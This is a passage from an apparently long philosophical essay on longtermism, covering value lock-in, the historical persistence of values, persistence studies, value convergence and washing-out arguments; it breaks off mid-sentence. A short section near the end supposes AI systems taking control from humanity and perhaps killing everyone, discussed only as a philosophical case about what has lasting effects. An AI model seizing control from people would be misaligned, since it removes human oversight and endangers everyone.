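MacAskill suggests that values which support a good long-term future might become locked in. Persson and Savulescu agree that values can lock in, but think longtermism is a poor candidate. It would first have to become a leading ideal throughout the world, and people find it hard to care about an abstract ideal that concerns strangers in the distant future. MacAskill took a long time to accept it. People with less moral motivation and less knowledge will probably never do so, and their preference for the near future and for their own group already obstructs action on climate change and global inequality. Locking in tolerance and hoping that better values win would not be enough either, because intolerant groups might exploit that tolerance to seize power.

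Persson and Savulescu conclude that we need moral enhancement, including by biological means, to make people less partial. They think we may also need cognitive enhancement, so people can better predict the effects of their actions.

Persson and Savulescu are probably right that most people won't become committed longtermists on their own, but that doesn't mean a good future requires most people to be committed. In the example of the million galaxies, people who cared a thousand times more about their own projects than about the shared good still had reason to vote for a tax to fund it. Persson and Savulescu could answer that voters must care at least a little about the shared good, and that many people may not care at all about beings living a million years from now.

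Moral enhancement has a similar problem. If people are too partial to adopt longtermism, they may also be too partial to accept a treatment that would make them give more weight to strangers' interests relative to their own. Some might accept it for other reasons, perhaps to have kinder children or calmer neighbours. If a government imposed it instead, that government would need to be more impartial than its citizens and would have to choose which motives to strengthen.

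## How long values have lasted, and whether they are converging: the historical evidence

People have kept written records of their moral views for only a few thousand years. Some of the values in those records lasted for most of that time, while others, such as the acceptance of slavery, collapsed within a few generations. Both are evidence about whether what we do about values now could still matter in the distant future.

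### Early plasticity, later rigidity

MacAskill thinks history often follows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". He compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot but is hard to change once cooled.

Some documents that MacAskill discusses in the End Notes to *What We Owe The Future* have become harder to change over time. The Codex Sinaiticus, a fourth-century Greek Bible, contains two books that are missing from today's New Testament, so Christians were apparently still settling which books belonged in it. Hardly anyone would now try to add one. The US Constitution has become harder to change too. Its most recent amendment took effect in 1992, but James Madison proposed it in 1789, and it might have stayed forgotten if an undergraduate had not come across it while researching a paper.

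MacAskill's main example is China, where several philosophies competed for influence during the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period that began around the sixth century BC. Confucians taught self-improvement and obedience to parents and rulers. Legalists thought that people were selfish and needed a strong state and heavy punishments. Mohists held that we should care about others as much as about ourselves and do whatever benefits the most people.

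In 221 BC the state of Qin, whose rulers favoured Legalism, conquered the rest of China and suppressed other schools of thought. The Qin dynasty fell 15 years later, and Confucianism eventually became the philosophy of government. According to a video by A Happier World, every later dynasty embraced it until the last one ended in 1912. The Communists suppressed it after 1949, but it is now reviving.

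This is an impressive record, but Confucianism took a long time to become entrenched. The historian Liang Cai counts only six Confucian officials in the roughly half-century reign of Emperor Wu, who is traditionally credited with making Confucianism the state doctrine. Twelve reached leading positions in the 25-year reign of Emperor Xuan, who came to the throne about 130 years after the Qin fell. It is also hard to say exactly which values had become dominant, because the early Han court had mixed Confucian rituals with Daoist beliefs and Legalist policies. MacAskill himself describes Chinese culture as rigid only by the time of the Song dynasty, which began in AD 960.

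An observer in 221 BC would have had good reason to think that Legalism had won permanently. So even if the pattern is real, we can't use it to recognise the moment when values become fixed.

### Was the abolition of slavery inevitable?

If the world would have abolished slavery anyway, moral change may depend on forces that campaigners can do little about. MacAskill leans towards the view that abolition depended on a movement that might never have existed. In that case, values that almost everyone now takes for granted could have turned out differently. He imagines history running many times up to today's level of technology. He thinks it more likely than not that in somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent of those runs, at least 1 per cent of the world's people would still be slaves.

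The historian Christopher Brown, whose research MacAskill relies on, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that abolition was "very unlikely" given the state of the world in the eighteenth century. Slavery had been normal for most of recorded history. Enslaved people had always tried to free themselves, and some critics had objected to the enslavement of particular groups, as the friar Bartolomé de las Casas did for Native Americans. But nobody had organised a movement to end slavery everywhere.

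A few rulers had abolished or restricted slavery for reasons of their own. The Chinese usurper Wang Mang, for example, abolished it in AD 17 to weaken the great landowning families, but it came back. In the 1620s, the rulers who later founded China's Qing dynasty had more than two million slaves and probably fewer than six million common subjects.

The best-known argument on the other side is economic. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution, and that British industrialists turned against slavery once it no longer served their interests. He also thought that the Caribbean colonies were producing too much sugar by 1806, and that this made it easy for Parliament to abolish the slave trade the following year. If Williams was right, economic change would probably have ended slavery even without the abolitionists' campaign.

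Later economic historians checked the figures and found that slavery was still thriving. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and British sugar consumption had grown by more than a third since 1787. When Britain freed the slaves in its colonies in the 1830s, taxpayers compensated the slaveholders with £20 million, and sugar cost consumers 48 per cent more in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery. Brown knows of no case in the Americas in which slaveholders gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

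These figures are strong evidence against the claim that abolition was good business for Britain. But growing wealth and education might still have made people less willing to tolerate slavery, even if it was profitable. Brown also rejects this explanation, because the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, as ancient Rome had been. This argument is less convincing, because the explanation concerns industrial wealth and mass education, which neither Rome nor eighteenth-century Europe had.

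Brown suggested that anyone who wants to explain abolition by economic development should look instead at the spread of political power to the middle classes. Many people were rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and they resented slave owners' privileges. Brown doesn't think this is enough to explain abolition, because the United States gave such people political power and still kept slavery for decades.

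When the interviewer asked for the least bad argument that abolition was inevitable, Brown mentioned the American Revolution and the claim that slave labour would have proved too inefficient for an industrial economy, but accepts neither argument. People have wanted slaves for many purposes besides profit, including sex, domestic service and loyal soldiers, and an industrial economy would not have removed these motives. Industrial economies can also use forced labour on a large scale, as Nazi Germany did with about 11 million forced labourers during the Second World War.

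Brown himself also suggests that if Britain had not lost its American colonies in the Revolution, planters in the American South and the Caribbean could have lobbied together, and British politicians might have thought an attack on slavery too dangerous. The historian Michael Taylor argues that even in the early 1830s, emancipation depended on the collapse of the Tory party, steady pressure from campaigners and a slave revolt in Jamaica. Without them, he thinks, it could have come decades later.

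Brown claims, though, that slavery in the British colonies could have lasted into the early twentieth century, a delay of less than a hundred years. That would have been terrible for millions of people, but it is a tiny part of a million years, as Plant pointed out about a longer delay. The historians make a good case that abolition could have come much later. The further claim that it might never have come depends mostly on the absence of any force that clearly guaranteed abolition.

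Brown also thinks the campaign for women's rights grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, which supports the objection that Huemer's liberal trends are not independent of one another.

### Persistence studies

Economists have tried to get beyond single cases by comparing many places. In a "persistence study", they test whether something that happened in a place long ago predicts the current attitudes of people who live there or whose ancestors did. Four of these studies directly concern values.

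Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) found that descendants of societies that used the plough have less egalitarian views about men and women, and that fewer of the women have jobs. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with a hoe, so it may have led men to work in the fields and women to work at home. The pattern also appeared among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country but whose ancestors came from different ones.

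Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) combined surveys of Africans with records of how many people slave traders had taken from each ethnic group. Members of the groups that lost the most people to the slave trade have less trust in their relatives, neighbours and local governments. To test whether the trade caused this lower trust, Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's distance from the coast, which affected its exposure to the trade.

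A study of German towns by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) spans the longest period. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many towns blamed the Jews and murdered them. Nearly 600 years later, those towns had more antisemitic violence in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi Party than towns without such killings. The link was weaker in towns with more trade or immigration.

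Giuliano and Nunn (2021) asked when people hold on to tradition. If conditions change little from one generation to the next, what worked for your grandparents will probably work for you. Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate varied between 20-year generations from 500 to 1900 and found that people whose ancestors lived in less stable climates care less about tradition today.

In *Persistence*, Sevilla (2021) re-examined seven such papers, including the ones on ploughs, African mistrust and German towns. The correlations averaged about 0.28, meaning that a difference of one standard deviation in the historical event went with a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. The average was only 0.11 in analyses designed to isolate cause and effect. These effects are modest. If the historical event were the only predictor, it would account for about 8 per cent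 (0.28²) of the variance in the outcome in the first case and about 1 per cent in the second.

MacAskill had discussed some of these studies in a draft of his book, and his foundation paid for Sevilla's review. Sevilla judged that together they gave "moderate evidence" of long-term effects passed down through families. MacAskill did not think this was enough and left the studies out of the book.

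### The problem of neighbouring places

One reason for doubt is that neighbouring places resemble each other. Suppose northern towns had more pogroms in the Middle Ages and more Nazi voters in 1928. The two facts might be unrelated, but a statistical test that treats every town as independent evidence will find a strong connection.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) shows how often similarity between neighbouring places can make unrelated past and present conditions look linked. Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each a "historical" score and a "modern" score. Neighbouring towns had similar scores, but the two sets of scores were unrelated. They then calculated the t-statistic, the size of an apparent effect divided by its standard error. Economists usually take a value above about 2 as evidence of a real effect, because chance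 alone should produce one only about 5 per cent of the time. In these simulations, the value was above 2 in 38 per cent of cases and above 4 in 8 per cent. The towns were so similar to their neighbours that, for estimating an average, all 250 provided only about as much information as 12 independent towns.

Conley and Kelly then repeated a main calculation from each of 30 published persistence studies. They first added simple controls for geography, such as latitude, longitude or region of the world. In a second version, they allowed for more flexible geographical trends and grouped the places into a few large clusters, usually four. The table gives the p-values for the four studies of values. A p-value is the probability that, if there were no effect, a result would be at least as strong as the one observed. Economists usually want it below 0.05.

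| Study | Observations | Original method | Simple controls | Trends and large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plough and gender roles | 139 | under 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Slave trade and mistrust | 17,644 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Pogroms and Nazi-era antisemitism | 320 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Climate and tradition | 72 | 0.011 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

With the second method, only two of the 30 studies had p-values below 0.05, and neither is in the table. In *Understanding Persistence*, an earlier analysis of 25 studies, Kelly found that simple checks for geographical trends typically more than halved the size of the effects.

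A high p-value doesn't show that there is no effect. As Conley and Kelly emphasise, history may matter as much as these economists believe or as little as most historians suspect, and the available data can't show which. Dividing the world into four clusters also makes the test demanding, since a t-statistic then has to reach about 3.2 rather than 2 to be significant.

Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, replied to earlier versions of the criticism. Voth accepted that economists sometimes misattribute effects or search for significant results, but questioned whether the criticisms were valid and concluded that "persistence is real". Voth thinks researchers should now study how persistence works and when it breaks down.

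The studies of immigrants' children offer another reply. If a region's soil, climate and trade routes stay the same, each generation there might form similar values without inheriting them, but that is much less plausible for people who grew up somewhere else. Sevilla thought the immigrant studies did suggest that families pass something on. Conley and Kelly didn't re-run those tests, but the immigrants' countries of origin also have neighbours that resemble them, so the same problem could arise there.

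The German study holds up fairly well, and its p-value stays close to the usual threshold. The African study does not hold up, although Sevilla came to trust it more after deciding that one earlier objection was unfair. That objection involved leaving out people from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, who were about a quarter of the sample. Together, the studies are weak evidence that values last for centuries, and certainly too weak for estimating how quickly values fade. Sevilla left open whether the effects usually shrink, stay the same or grow.

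These studies are also subject to selection bias. Economists look for past events that left a trace, and journals are more likely to publish papers that find one, so the average value has probably lasted less well than the values in these studies. If Voigtländer, Voth, Giuliano and Nunn are right that trade, migration and changing conditions weaken tradition, values may also last less well in future than they did in the Middle Ages.

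### Are values converging?

The most influential case that societies' values are converging comes from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in about a hundred countries about their beliefs roughly every five years, and argued that modernisation changes values in a predictable order. As countries industrialise, people become less religious and less deferential to tradition. When countries later move from factories to knowledge work, people worry less about survival and care more about self-expression, which includes tolerance and individual choice. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds that even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

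But the same surveys show long-standing differences. China and South Korea, which share a Confucian heritage, score highly on secular values but only about average on self-expression, where Protestant countries in Europe score much higher. MacAskill treats these results as suggestive rather than conclusive, because the scores use only a handful of the survey's questions and a country's average answer sometimes changes dramatically from one survey to the next.

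Diet is another example. Household surveys from the late 1990s put the share of vegetarians at 34 per cent in India and 3.6 per cent in Brazil. Other estimates show a smaller gap, but MacAskill thinks the gap is large and has deep historical roots.

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested for convergence more directly in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). They compared 76 countries using seven waves of the World Values Survey, from 1981 to 2022. On average, the countries' values moved further apart. They diverged most on questions about tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries pulled away from the rest of the world. Countries in the same region, however, became more alike.

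This finding is evidence against the view that the world's values are already converging, but it doesn't refute Inglehart and Welzel. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises from 30 to 80 per cent in a rich country and from 20 to 30 per cent in a poor one. The gap has grown from 10 points to 50, even though both countries moved in the same direction. If the poor country later gets rich and follows the same path, the gap will close. Forty years of survey data are not enough to tell whether such a gap is temporary.

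Even if poorer countries catch up, we would need to know why before expecting the trend to continue. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest liberal values might have spread because of who happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. If the Industrial Revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Alternatively, liberal societies might have done better economically because their economies needed educated and independent workers. In that case, the trend could stop or reverse if AGI made human labour worthless.

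### Is the present unusually plastic?

MacAskill believes we are living through a worldwide version of the Hundred Schools of Thought, in which several moral outlooks compete and none has yet won. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objected that MacAskill offers no way to measure how plastic a society is, and little evidence that ours is especially so. MacAskill himself writes of the "homogeneity" of the modern world and a "single global culture". Alex SL, a commenter on Schliesser's post, thought values were far more diverse before European colonialism, when the Aztecs, for example, still practised human sacrifice.

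MacAskill could reply that diversity and plasticity are different things. A thousand isolated tribes whose customs never change would be diverse but rigid, while the values of a world where everybody followed the same fashions could be uniform and still change every decade. But this makes Schliesser's demand for a measure more pressing. To know whether values are still malleable, we would need to know how often people succeed in changing a society's values and how much effort it takes, and counting competing outlooks doesn't measure either.

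Schliesser's second objection concerns institutions. The Hundred Schools largely coincided with the Warring States period, when China was divided among rival powers. Renaissance Italy was similarly divided, violent and full of new ideas. Schliesser suggests that many outlooks can flourish when no empire is strong enough to suppress them. Free speech or a complex division of labour might have the same effect without war. On this view, people who fear rigidity should study the institutions that protect disagreement. MacAskill mentions these institutions but, according to Schliesser, does not use them in his argument.

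Schliesser's view fits the Chinese evidence better than the metaphor of cooling glass does. Glass cools by itself, but the competition between the schools gave way to official doctrine after one state conquered the others. Most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values also involve conquest. MacAskill does give politics some role, since he counts a world government among the possible routes to lock-in. But if Schliesser is right, values could stay open to change for as long as power remains divided, however old the civilisation becomes.

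MacAskill argues that writing allowed ideas to influence people for thousands of years, and that AI could extend that influence to millions of years. Schliesser replies that writing doesn't limit the number of ideas people can express, and that its invention caused an explosion of cultural variety.

Both are right about writing. It preserved the sayings of Confucius, but also those of his rivals and centuries of commentary that changed what Confucianism meant. A technology that preserves an idea doesn't keep it in power unless somebody also excludes the alternatives, as the Qin tried to do by burning books. Their failure is some evidence that this was difficult with ancient technology.

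### From centuries to millions of years

*The Weight of Forever*, Wolfendale's review of MacAskill's book, complains that its historical stories make the future seem "equally legible". The timescales do differ greatly. Two thousand years, roughly how long Confucianism guided Chinese government, is 0.2 per cent of a million years.

Confucianism's long record is weak evidence about whether a system of values could last a million years. Suppose that an established system has a 1 per cent chance of ending in any given century. It then has an 82 per cent chance of lasting 2,000 years, but almost no chance of lasting a million. If the risk is instead one in a million per century, the system is nearly certain to last 2,000 years and has a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million. Confucianism's record is almost as likely on the first assumption as on the second, so it gives us hardly any reason to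 prefer one to the other. The record is even weaker evidence if we chose Confucianism because it lasted.

Historical evidence can rule out some claims about shorter periods. It shows that values can outlive the people and governments that first promoted them, and that a society can abandon a practice it has accepted for thousands of years. But few people are known to have set out to influence the distant future and succeeded. For example, German towns where people murdered their Jewish neighbours in 1349 tended to give the Nazis a larger share of the vote, though the murderers did not intend this.

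When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for up to 200 years. By 1990, Boston's fund had grown 78-fold after inflation and Philadelphia's 36-fold. Franklin's plan worked, but it only required people to follow his instructions about money, not to share his values. Even so, the two funds ended up with very different amounts, despite starting with the same sum and similar instructions.

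A system of values would have an even chance of lasting a million years if its risk of ending were about 0.007 per cent per century. Nobody could detect a risk that small in a few thousand years of records. Anyone who expects present values to last that long therefore needs an argument that future societies will be able to preserve values in ways past societies could not.

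## Washing out: the claim that only extinction has lasting effects

If history gives so little reason to expect values to last, people who care about the distant future might do better to concentrate on survival. Persistence scepticism supports this conclusion. It holds that the effects of every event except the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually wash out. On this view, reforming a government or improving a society's morals may do good for centuries, but only survival makes a difference for millions of years. A follower of maxipok could then admit that the futures in which civilisation survives differ enormously in value, but ignore the differences because nobody can have a lasting effect on them.

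### Fading, unpredictability and cancellation

People who say that an effect will wash out may mean that it will fade, that nobody can predict whether it will be good or bad, or that its good and bad possibilities cancel out.

Thorstad notes in *The scope of longtermism* that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, so the effects of the 1945 atomic bombings seem to have faded. Rome's destruction of Carthage, by contrast, had lasting effects, because it strengthened Rome and changed the course of Western civilisation. But it is hard even now to say whether the world is better for it, and a Roman general could not have known. Thorstad illustrates cancellation with a driver who might crash into either the future founder of a world government or the founder's chief opponent. Either accident could matter for thousands of years, but if they are equally likely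 and have equal and opposite effects, they add nothing to the expected long-term value of the drive.

Effects that cancel in expectation may not cancel in fact, since a driver who kills the founder does change history. Unpredictable effects also cancel in expectation only if the good and bad possibilities almost exactly balance. Suppose a policy has a 51 per cent chance of adding a trillion worthwhile lives to the future and a 49 per cent chance of removing a trillion. We could hardly predict which it would do, but it would add 20 billion lives in expectation.

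The effects of our actions may fade because of our ignorance. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney imagines someone who knows the chances of every outcome of every available action. That person could write a book of instructions for putting humanity on a better course, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade powerful people to follow it. Tarsney concludes that if we can't improve the distant future, it is because we know too little. Lasting improvements are probably possible, but we may not know which changes would last or how to make them last.

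### Thorstad's three limiting factors

Some longtermists think that in many decisions, the best option has expected long-term benefits so large that they "swamp" the short-term effects of every available option. Thorstad thinks such options are rare and gives three reasons.

Thorstad uses "rapid diminution" to mean that the probability of a long-term effect falls much faster than its size grows. Suppose an action's long-term effect follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance that it saves more than 50 lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance that it saves a billion is far too small to matter. If instead a benefit ten times as large were always a tenth as likely, the chance of saving a billion lives would add as much to the expected value as the chance of saving ten.

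Thorstad's evidence is that even huge events often leave few traces. Economists compared heavily and lightly bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam about half a century later and found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption. Comparing areas matters because a city that regains its old population might have grown larger still without the bombing. Some historical effects do seem to have lasted, such as the African slave trade's effect on mistrust, but the short-term effects were usually about as important. This is good evidence that lasting effects are unusual, but much weaker evidence about how quickly their probability falls with size. A modest number of case studies would probably miss a one-in-a-million effect, and a longtermist may care most about effects like that.

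Thorstad uses "washing out" to mean that an action's possible long-term benefits and harms cancel in expectation. Somebody who knew nothing about an action's long-term value would have no reason to think it good rather than bad. Weak evidence should change that view only slightly, and Thorstad thinks our evidence is usually weak. Outside a few sciences, Thorstad knows of no studies that test forecasts made centuries ahead, and very few economists or risk analysts are willing to make such forecasts. Value is also harder to forecast than any one thing that contributes to it. We can predict roughly how many malaria deaths a supply of bed nets will prevent, but the nets' value also depends on any effects they have on population, economic growth and government services.

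In a formal version, which Thorstad takes from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, someone who receives a forecast s should expect a value of only D × s, where

D = 1 / (1 + σ_ε² / σ_U²)

Here σ_U is the standard deviation of the values they thought possible beforehand, which centre on zero, and σ_ε is the standard deviation of the forecast's errors. If σ_ε is three times σ_U, then D is 0.1, and a forecast of 1,000 lives saved counts as 100. If σ_ε is a thousand times σ_U, the same forecast counts as a thousandth of a life. But D never reaches zero, so a large enough forecast could still count for a lot, and the argument succeeds only if forecasts lose accuracy faster than the stakes grow.

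The remaining factor is option unawareness. People can't choose what they haven't thought of. Someone running from attackers down an alley might be able to break a weak pipe and spray them with steam, but does nothing wrong by running on if this never comes to mind. Likewise, there may be seventeen children somewhere whose treatment for blindness, on exactly the right days, would set humanity on a better course. A donor with $5,000 can't identify them, and in practice chooses among perhaps half a dozen charities.

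The number of options matters because a single extraordinary one can make the distant future decisive. If each option independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being extraordinary, a dozen options would have a 0.0012 per cent chance of including one, while ten million would almost certainly include one. Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research to find better options. Thorstad accepts that this may help where a few hours of reading would reveal the answer, but is more concerned with options that are much harder to find.

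### The asteroid exception

Thorstad accepts that longtermism may be true in some cases. The main example is the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects funded by the US Congress that has found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. The three factors matter little here because survival can last for a very long time, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and Congress already knew that a survey was possible.

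Asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries. Thorstad supposes that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that the future would otherwise contain at least 10¹³ lives. If the survey removed this risk for a century, it would save

10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,700

future lives in expectation, at about $42,000 each. Thorstad gives a cost of $7, which seems to leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. The difference matters because the best short-term charities save a life for several thousand dollars. On the lowest estimate of future population, they do more good than the survey. With 10¹⁵ future lives, however, the survey's cost falls to about $420 per life, and some estimates of the future population are vastly higher.

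In a talk on an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad said that longtermism is plausibly true for philanthropists choosing among all causes, though not for those choosing between two deworming programmes. In the later paper, Thorstad is more guarded and argues that the three factors also weaken the case for work on engineered pandemics and AI. These risks are harder to forecast than asteroids, and efforts to reduce them can backfire. For example, effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make the industry more careful, but they may instead have helped to pay for dangerous AI systems.

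Even the guarded concession could apply to many decisions. Anyone deciding where to give a dollar could give it to asteroid monitoring. If that dollar would do more good in the long term than any other could do in the short term, longtermism is true of every unrestricted donation. But an extra dollar may now achieve much less than the first did, because astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids.

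The exception also seems to favour survival over other long-term aims. Commenting on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, Artūrs Kaņepājs wrote that longtermists concentrate on extinction and similar permanent changes because these are "absorbing states", which the world never leaves once it has entered them. Their effects don't fade, and since nothing further changes, forecasts don't get worse over longer periods. But this is true of any absorbing state, so it makes extinction special only if there are no others.

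### Tarsney's model

Tarsney models fading mathematically by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. The first is public health programmes in poor countries, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. We can count this as one unit of value. The second is reducing existential risk.

A longtermist who wants to make a lasting difference hopes that the world will stay in a better state when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. A good law, for example, achieves little in the long run if the next government repeals it or would have passed it anyway. Tarsney uses the term "nullifying event" for anything after which it no longer matters whether the intervention succeeded. If the aim is survival, a later extinction would be one, and so would the rise of another civilisation in our place.

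These events arrive at a constant rate of r per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so an effect lasts 1/r years on average. If r is 0.1 per cent a year, an effect lasts 1,000 years on average and has about a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, r must be about 0.00007 per cent a year, or 0.007 per cent per century.

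In the steady-state version, humanity stays in the solar system and produces the same amount of value every year. The expected value of the money spent on existential risk is then

EV = p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

The model starts counting 1,000 years from now, and p is how much the money raises the probability that humanity survives until then. Civilisation produces v units of value a year, and T is when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which Tarsney puts at 500 million years. Tarsney deliberately chooses a very low p of 2 in 100 trillion, by assuming that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years would improve the chance of survival by one percentage point. With v at 600,000 units, roughly today's level, reducing existential risk beats public health only if r is below 0.0000012 per cent a year, or one nullifying event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers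 this condition extremely demanding.

The growth version assumes that humanity settles other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The formula becomes

EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ (v + w × n(st)) e^(−rt) dt

where w is the value produced each year around an average settled star and n(st) is the number of stars within the distance that settlers moving at speed s cover in t years. (T is now the time when the last stars burn out.) The volume of settled space grows with the cube of time, so a civilisation that lasts has far more to offer. The threshold for r rises to about 0.0135 per cent a year, or one event every 7,400 years. Growth also makes the result very sensitive to r. If value grows with t³, the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴ when T is far enough away, so dividing r by ten multiplies the value by 10,000.

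These thresholds depend heavily on Tarsney's cautious assumptions. If $1 million improved the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much value as it does today, r would only have to be below about 0.6 per cent a year, even if humanity never settled other star systems.

We also don't know r, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. Tarsney thinks we should give at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to the settlement of other stars and, if that happens, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to r being 0.0001 per cent or lower. With the other cautious assumptions unchanged, the money spent on existential risk is then worth at least 47 units, or 47 times as much as if it were spent on public health. But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-million probability, and even in that scenario the money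 has only a minuscule chance of making any difference. Tarsney therefore thinks the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but may depend on a fanatical willingness to act on tiny probabilities.

### Why survival might outlast better values

Tarsney expects r to be higher for changes in values and institutions than for survival, because later people can more easily undo such changes, or make them even if we don't. In the growth version, if r were ten times as high for a moral reform as for survival, the reform's expected value could fall by a factor of 10,000. This is a good argument for prioritizing extinction prevention, and it doesn't depend on values converging.

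But it isn't enough for r to be high in the most likely case. Suppose we are 99 per cent confident that a reform's r is 1 per cent a year, and think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 0.0001 per cent. The reform's expected duration is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years

and almost all of this comes from the less likely case. With growth, the less likely case matters even more. So a persistence sceptic has to be nearly certain that values will never become much harder to change than they have been in the past.

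Constant change doesn't always make effects fade, either. Tarsney describes a society whose moral values keep getting better or worse at random, one step at a time. A reform that improves them by one step leaves them one step better, in expectation, at every later time. For that expected effect to fade, something would have to pull the values back towards where they would otherwise have been, as something evidently did in the bombed cities. There may or may not be such a pull on values.

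### Schwitzgebel's washout argument

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we can't be justified in believing that anything we can do now, even reducing the risk of extinction, will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now.

One argument is that the universe may last for ever and everything we do may have infinitely many good and bad effects. Adding them up gives ∞ − ∞, which has no defined value. Even a small chance of this makes an action's expected value undefined. This is a serious problem for anyone who counts all effects equally, but it applies to buying bed nets as much as to preventing extinction. A longtermist could avoid it by ignoring everything after the stars burn out, which would still leave trillions of years. Schwitzgebel replies that if our ignorance justifies stopping there, it might also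 justify stopping much earlier.

Schwitzgebel also argues that we have no idea which actions would be good for the world in a billion years. Suppose a nuclear war had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but would otherwise frighten the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 per cent a century. Over 10,000 years, the war would raise humanity's chance of survival from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent. Alternatively, if we died out peacefully, a gentler species might evolve that was less likely to destroy itself. Schwitzgebel's point is that such stories are easy to invent and that we lack good ways to choose between them and the stories longtermists prefer, not that we should welcome war or extinction.

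But we are not equally ignorant about everything, and some of the stories are less plausible than others. The nuclear war helps only if the survivors stay frightened for a very long time. If they went back to their old habits after 1,000 years, the war would lower humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years to about 12.7 per cent. Schwitzgebel also accepts that if we could obliterate the whole Earth, it would be reasonable to think this might well make the distant future much worse.

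Schwitzgebel's remaining argument is that small risks compound. If a good plan has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each million years, its chance of lasting a billion years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. That alone would not make the distant future negligible, because the number of lives at stake could be large enough to compensate. But Schwitzgebel thinks the real odds are far worse, and that success might require a thousand separate pieces of luck, each with a one-in-ten chance. No realistic number of future lives could make up for that. However, this reasoning has the same weakness as relying on a single estimate of r. Even a small chance that civilisation will become very stable could account for most of the expected value.

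### Replacement civilisations

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that extinction is less of a special case than people who doubt that other events have lasting effects suppose. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually evolve high intelligence and rebuild civilisation. The Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which may be long enough for this to happen. Even if no such species evolved, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

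If we treat both figures as exactly 50 per cent, the chance that nobody replaces us is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent. Persistence sceptics say that we can't predict how good a civilisation's distant future will be, so it would be natural for them to expect a replacement to be as good as we would have been. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75 per cent less than it first seemed. If a catastrophe destroyed all life on Earth, only the aliens could replace us, so the reduction would be about 50 per cent.

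This calculation leaves out the wait. A species that took 300 million years to appear would miss 30 per cent of the billion years for which Ord expects the Earth to stay habitable. The wait would be a much smaller share of the time available if the new species went on to settle galaxies that last for many billions of years, which is also why Bostrom thought a delay of a few decades unimportant.

Extinction would still be important even after a 75 per cent reduction, which is small compared with the uncertainty about r. That uncertainty can change the value of preventing extinction by a factor of a million or more. But if we might be replaced, then to think survival good we have to believe both that a human future would be better than an empty universe and that the replacements would not be much better than us. If they would be a third better, in expectation, then 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, and human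 extinction would make no difference to the expected long-term value of our part of the universe.

### AI takeover

If AI systems took control from humanity, and perhaps killed everyone, they would probably build a civilisation of their own. Persistence scepticism therefore supports preventing the end of civilisation, but gives no reason to prioritise AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The exception is an AI that would destroy civilisation altogether, including itself. Otherwise, a takeover would be bad in the long run only if the AIs' civilisation were worse than ours and stayed worse.

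MacAskill suspects that most of his readers do think so. He asks why they can judge between humans and AIs but not, for example, between a future dominated by the United States and one dominated by China. In both cases, an event this century affects how good civilisation's future will be, not just whether civilisation survives.

A sceptic could reply that the difference between humans and AIs is much larger. If the AIs weren't conscious, their civilisation might have nothing good about it, and one could be more confident of that than of anything about American or Chinese rule in a million years. This is a reasonable basis for worrying more about AI takeover, but it concerns the quality of a surviving civilisation. Anyone who argues this way has therefore given up the view that only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, and would have to consider other lasting differences in quality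 case by case, including those among futures that humans control.

### Persistence without predictability

To show that something besides extinction matters in the very long run, MacAskill looks for effects that meet three conditions:

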